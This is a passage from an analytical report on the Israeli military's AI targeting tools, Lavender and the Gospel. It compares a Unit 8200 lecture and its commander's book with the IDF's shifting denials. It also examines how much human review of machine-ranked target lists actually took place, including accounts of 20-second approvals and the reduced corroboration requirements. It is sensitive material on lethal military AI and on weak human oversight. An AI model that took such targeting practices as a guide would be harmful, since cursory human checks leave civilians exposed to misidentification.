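Abraham's other piece of evidence is *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 told him that the author was the unit's commander. Davies and McKernan named the commander as Yossi Sariel in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*. They had confirmed his authorship with multiple sources, and the Amazon edition also led back to a private Google account in his name.

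Sariel took command in February 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns*, and Israel Hayom (2024) reported his resignation in September 2024. He therefore led the unit during the May 2021 operation, the lecture and the first eleven months of the war. The book shows what Sariel, as the colonel's commander, wanted from this technology.

Sariel complains in the book that people are a bottleneck because they can't produce enough targets each day of a war, however many work on the job. He wanted a "target machine", software that weighs "hundreds and thousands" of features. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own. He writes that an army could use it to create tens of thousands of targets.

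The system Sariel describes closely resembles Lavender, and its scale is closer to Lavender's 37,000 names than to the 200 targets of May 2021. Sariel also writes that humans would still make the decision to attack, as the colonel told his audience two years later. But Sariel counts both finding and approving targets as part of the bottleneck. A commander who thinks approval takes too long has a reason to shorten it, and the officers say the army did so.

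The book only proposes the machine, so it isn't evidence that the unit built it or of what the unit called it. The book also isn't independent of the lecture, since the colonel worked for Sariel and may have been describing his commander's programme. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, Sariel also championed the Gospel, which runs on hundreds of predictive algorithms, so some of what he writes about target machines may refer to that system. But the features that Human Rights Watch cites from the book, such as shared chat groups and changed phones, are used to judge people rather than buildings, and they fit Lavender and the colonel's tool much better than the Gospel.

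## Does the lecture contradict the military's denials?

One sentence in the denials is very hard to reconcile with the lecture. On 3 April 2024, the day +972 Magazine published the officers' accounts, the IDF said that it did not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or "tries to predict whether a person is a ...". The Washington Times (2024) dates the statement to that evening. Less than fourteen months earlier, Colonel Yoav had told a university audience about software that finds unknown militants by their resemblance to known ones.

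The IDF's other denials fare better, mostly because they deny something narrower.

### How the wording changed

In its April statement, the IDF told the Guardian that the "system" the newspaper had asked about was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, repeated this four days later, according to UPI (2024). The IDF was less absolute in its reply to +972 Magazine, where it spoke of "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", the army's term for building the case that someone is a legitimate target. That description could also apply to the colonel's software.

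Davies and McKernan then asked the IDF about the video of the lecture. The IDF replied with a different denial and said it saw no contradiction.

The documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, raised the subject again in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*, the film draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) printed the IDF's seven-point response. On 19 October the IDF also updated its June 2024 paper on data tools, without marking what had changed.

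| Date | What the IDF says it does not do |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2024 | Use AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" |
| April 2024, about the video | Use systems that "choose targets for attack" |
| June 2024 paper, as updated in October 2026 | Use tools that "autonomously select targets for attack" |
| 1 October 2026 | Let AI select targets "independently" |

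Only the first of these mentions prediction. The IDF may have noticed that its original sentence was too broad, since a press office can easily overstate when answering questions about a secret unit's software. Or it may have preferred not to discuss the subject. It has apparently never withdrawn the April sentence, and nothing it said in 2026 changes its official position that people identify the targets and Lavender only helps them.

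### Prediction, selection and review

The dispute conflates three claims: that software predicts who is a militant, that software selects whom to attack, and that people check its output properly. The lecture is direct evidence that software predicts who is a militant. It contains little about how targets are selected, except that the unit sets a threshold for the whole list, and its only evidence about human checking is the colonel's assurance that people decide.

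The IDF responded to the video by denying that it selects targets automatically, which did not address whether it uses machine learning to predict who is a militant. The Guardian noted that the accusation was not one of fully automatic selection.

Predicting that someone is a member is close to selecting them as a target, though. UPI couldn't see what distinction Shoshani was drawing, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, which makes a database of members a list of potential targets. The IDF's April statement supports part of this argument, because it describes anyone identified as a member of an armed group such as Hamas's military wing as a lawful target. The only step left between the software's prediction and a target is checking that the prediction is right. If officers barely check, the software selects the targets in practice, even though a person approves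 each one.

### Could the April sentence still be true?

It seems unlikely that the unit had retired the colonel's tool before the IDF issued its denial. In February 2023 the colonel called the software "one of the tools we use", and less than eight months later Israel was at war with the group whose members the software was good at finding. The IDF could also have settled the matter by telling the Guardian that the tool was out of use, but it said something else. Retirement is still possible, since the denial is in the present tense and the officers told +972 Magazine that the army had by then stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes. But even if the tool was out of use in March 2024, the IDF was replying to claims about the autumn of 2023, so its denial would have been true but misleading.

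The IDF can more easily defend the word "identifies", because it uses "identification" to mean a formal act by an analyst. A November 2023 post about the Gospel, which The Washington Times quotes in translation, contrasts the machine's "recommendation" with "the identification performed by a person". The colonel's remark that "using the system, we managed to identify" squad commanders fits this usage, since the officers do the identifying. If the April sentence had ended at "operatives", the lecture wouldn't contradict it.

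But the military separately denies prediction in the same sentence, and the formal meaning of "identify" does not help reconcile that denial with the lecture. It seems strained to argue that a ranking merely puts people in order and predicts nothing about any of them, because the order reflects how likely each person is to be a militant, the unit applies a cutoff to it, and the colonel said the purpose was "finding new terrorists".

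A third possibility is that the IDF's denial of prediction applied only to Lavender, which it had been asked about. But the denial comes in a paragraph about the military's tools in general, and the statement turns to Lavender only in the next one. The narrower reading wouldn't resolve the contradiction anyway, because the colonel was describing either Lavender, which would mean that Lavender makes predictions, or another tool of exactly the kind the IDF said it didn't use.

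Later reporting makes the denial even harder to defend. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's membership scores to the Washington Post for its December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The investigation dates Lavender's development to 2020, which fits the colonel's account of a first use in May 2021 much better than +972's statement that the army developed it for the current war. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises an April 2025 New York Times report that drew on interviews with nine senior Israeli and American officials. According to that report, Israel built Lavender before the war, and the system included a database of verified Hamas members and helped predict who else might belong.

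That description suggests how someone could call Lavender a database in good faith. Lavender may hold a verified list and scores that a model computes from it, and an analyst who only looked people up would see a database. The IDF writes in its paper that its tools produce no "new intelligence that could not otherwise be accessed" by an analyst. This is true of a score only in the sense that it comes from records the unit already has. The score is still a new claim about a person, and no analyst could have worked it out by hand for two million people.

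Elliott tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the IDF describes how it designed the tools, while the officers describe how they were used in a war. This explains the dispute about human review well, but not the one about prediction, because the colonel was describing the design. Elliott also pictures Lavender as a filter whose criteria people write, like a map application that shows nearby cafés. Such a filter would be close to the database the IDF describes, but the colonel's slides, as +972 describes them, show software that learns the criteria from known militants.

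The IDF is much more open about software that suggests objects. Its paper says that the Gospel suggests physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation", which is effectively a prediction about buildings. In 2026 a senior military official told Ynetnews that AI was helping the air force plan strikes in Iran and Lebanon, and the site described a system for finding missile launchers. The IDF has published no comparable description of software that suggests people. The lecture comes closest, and it was given by a serving officer whose appearance the IDF had approved.

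Taken together, the lecture and the two newspapers' reporting make it very likely that the April sentence was simply wrong.

### What did the officers check?

The colonel's assurance that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" may well have been accurate when he gave it. According to the Washington Post's sources, the rules originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. The army reduced this to one at the start of the war.

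The safeguards the IDF describes are still substantial. It says that an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a much more cursory check for junior militants. B., the senior officer, said he spent "20 seconds for each target" and did dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He mentioned how quickly one can tell a man's voice from a woman's, so the check presumably involved listening to calls. An officer would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but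 not if he had given it to his brother.

Such a check might satisfy the rule that Lavender can't be the sole basis for a target, since the target's sex is a second piece of information. But it fails the IDF's other requirement, an independent examination by an analyst. If B. is right, either the army broke its own directives or someone had relaxed them. Elliott observed in 2024 that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. Much of what the IDF has said about review since then describes what its directives require, which doesn't rule out that officers ignored them.

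The sources in the NZ Herald give a more mixed picture. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. In some cases, badly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One person called halving the intelligence work "okay, because it's war", and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work". These sources are also anonymous, and some may be the same people Abraham interviewed. But they describe careful checks as well as careless ones, so they don't seem to be just repeating his article. Practice probably varied by unit and by week.

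The 20-second check seems to have had more to do with priorities than with a shortage of people. According to the same investigation, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had worked eight-hour shifts on nothing but Lavender's 37,000 names, they could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about eight days, or five hours on each and finished in 77 days. The real capacity was lower, because they also had buildings to vet and not every soldier was an analyst. An officer who defended the practice also described it as a matter of priorities, telling +972 that with a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". His account is more credible because he wasn't a critic of the policy.

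The pressure came from the top of the government. Ben Daniel recounts an exchange, first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, from about 48 hours into the war. When Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. So approval was still limiting the number of strikes at that point.

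Elliott thinks review had already become implausibly fast. The air force announced 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at any one time. That would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied below the essay that a lawyer need not review every target, and that scholars should treat reporting from unnamed sources with extreme caution. Cox is right that the number of lawyers proves little. The figures are also almost no evidence about Lavender, because many of the first targets were probably sites the army already knew, and according to the officers, the wholesale use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks later.

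It is also unclear how much a second approval adds. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on a computer's output even when they had contradictory information. To guard against this, a commander at least needs to know that a computer was involved. The Washington Post's sources say that senior commanders typically didn't know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former official said. Such a commander can weigh the expected harm to civilians but has no particular reason to doubt that the target is a militant.

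### Did the witnesses see only the first stage?

The IDF's best reply to the officers is that they didn't see enough of the process. In i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official says that targeting has seven stages and that everyone interviewed for the film served in the first and had no access to the rest. Two weeks earlier, the IDF had said that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army at all. The official may have inferred their roles from the jobs they describe in the film. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the filmmakers wouldn't give the IDF a copy, so it had to base its formal response on public reporting and the account of a representative who attended a screening.

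The objection is strong on some subjects. An intelligence officer who remembers an early estimate of the civilians in a building may not know what precautions others took later. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that air force operations staff and legal officials take part in the decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared near the target.

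This argument has much less force on the question of whether a man is a militant at all. By the IDF's own account, intelligence analysts decide that first, and the people who plan the strike rely on their decision. An officer who works at that first stage is the right witness on how it is done. A pilot who diverts a missile because children have walked into view protects the children, but can't tell whether the intended target is really a civil defense worker with a militant's old phone.

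Later stages could still catch such a mistake if somebody there reopened the file. Elliott reports that, according to Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposed and send them back. Mimran gives no figures. The weekly share of Lavender's names that reviewers rejected would be much better evidence about human review than the wording of any directive, and the IDF presumably has the records to calculate it.
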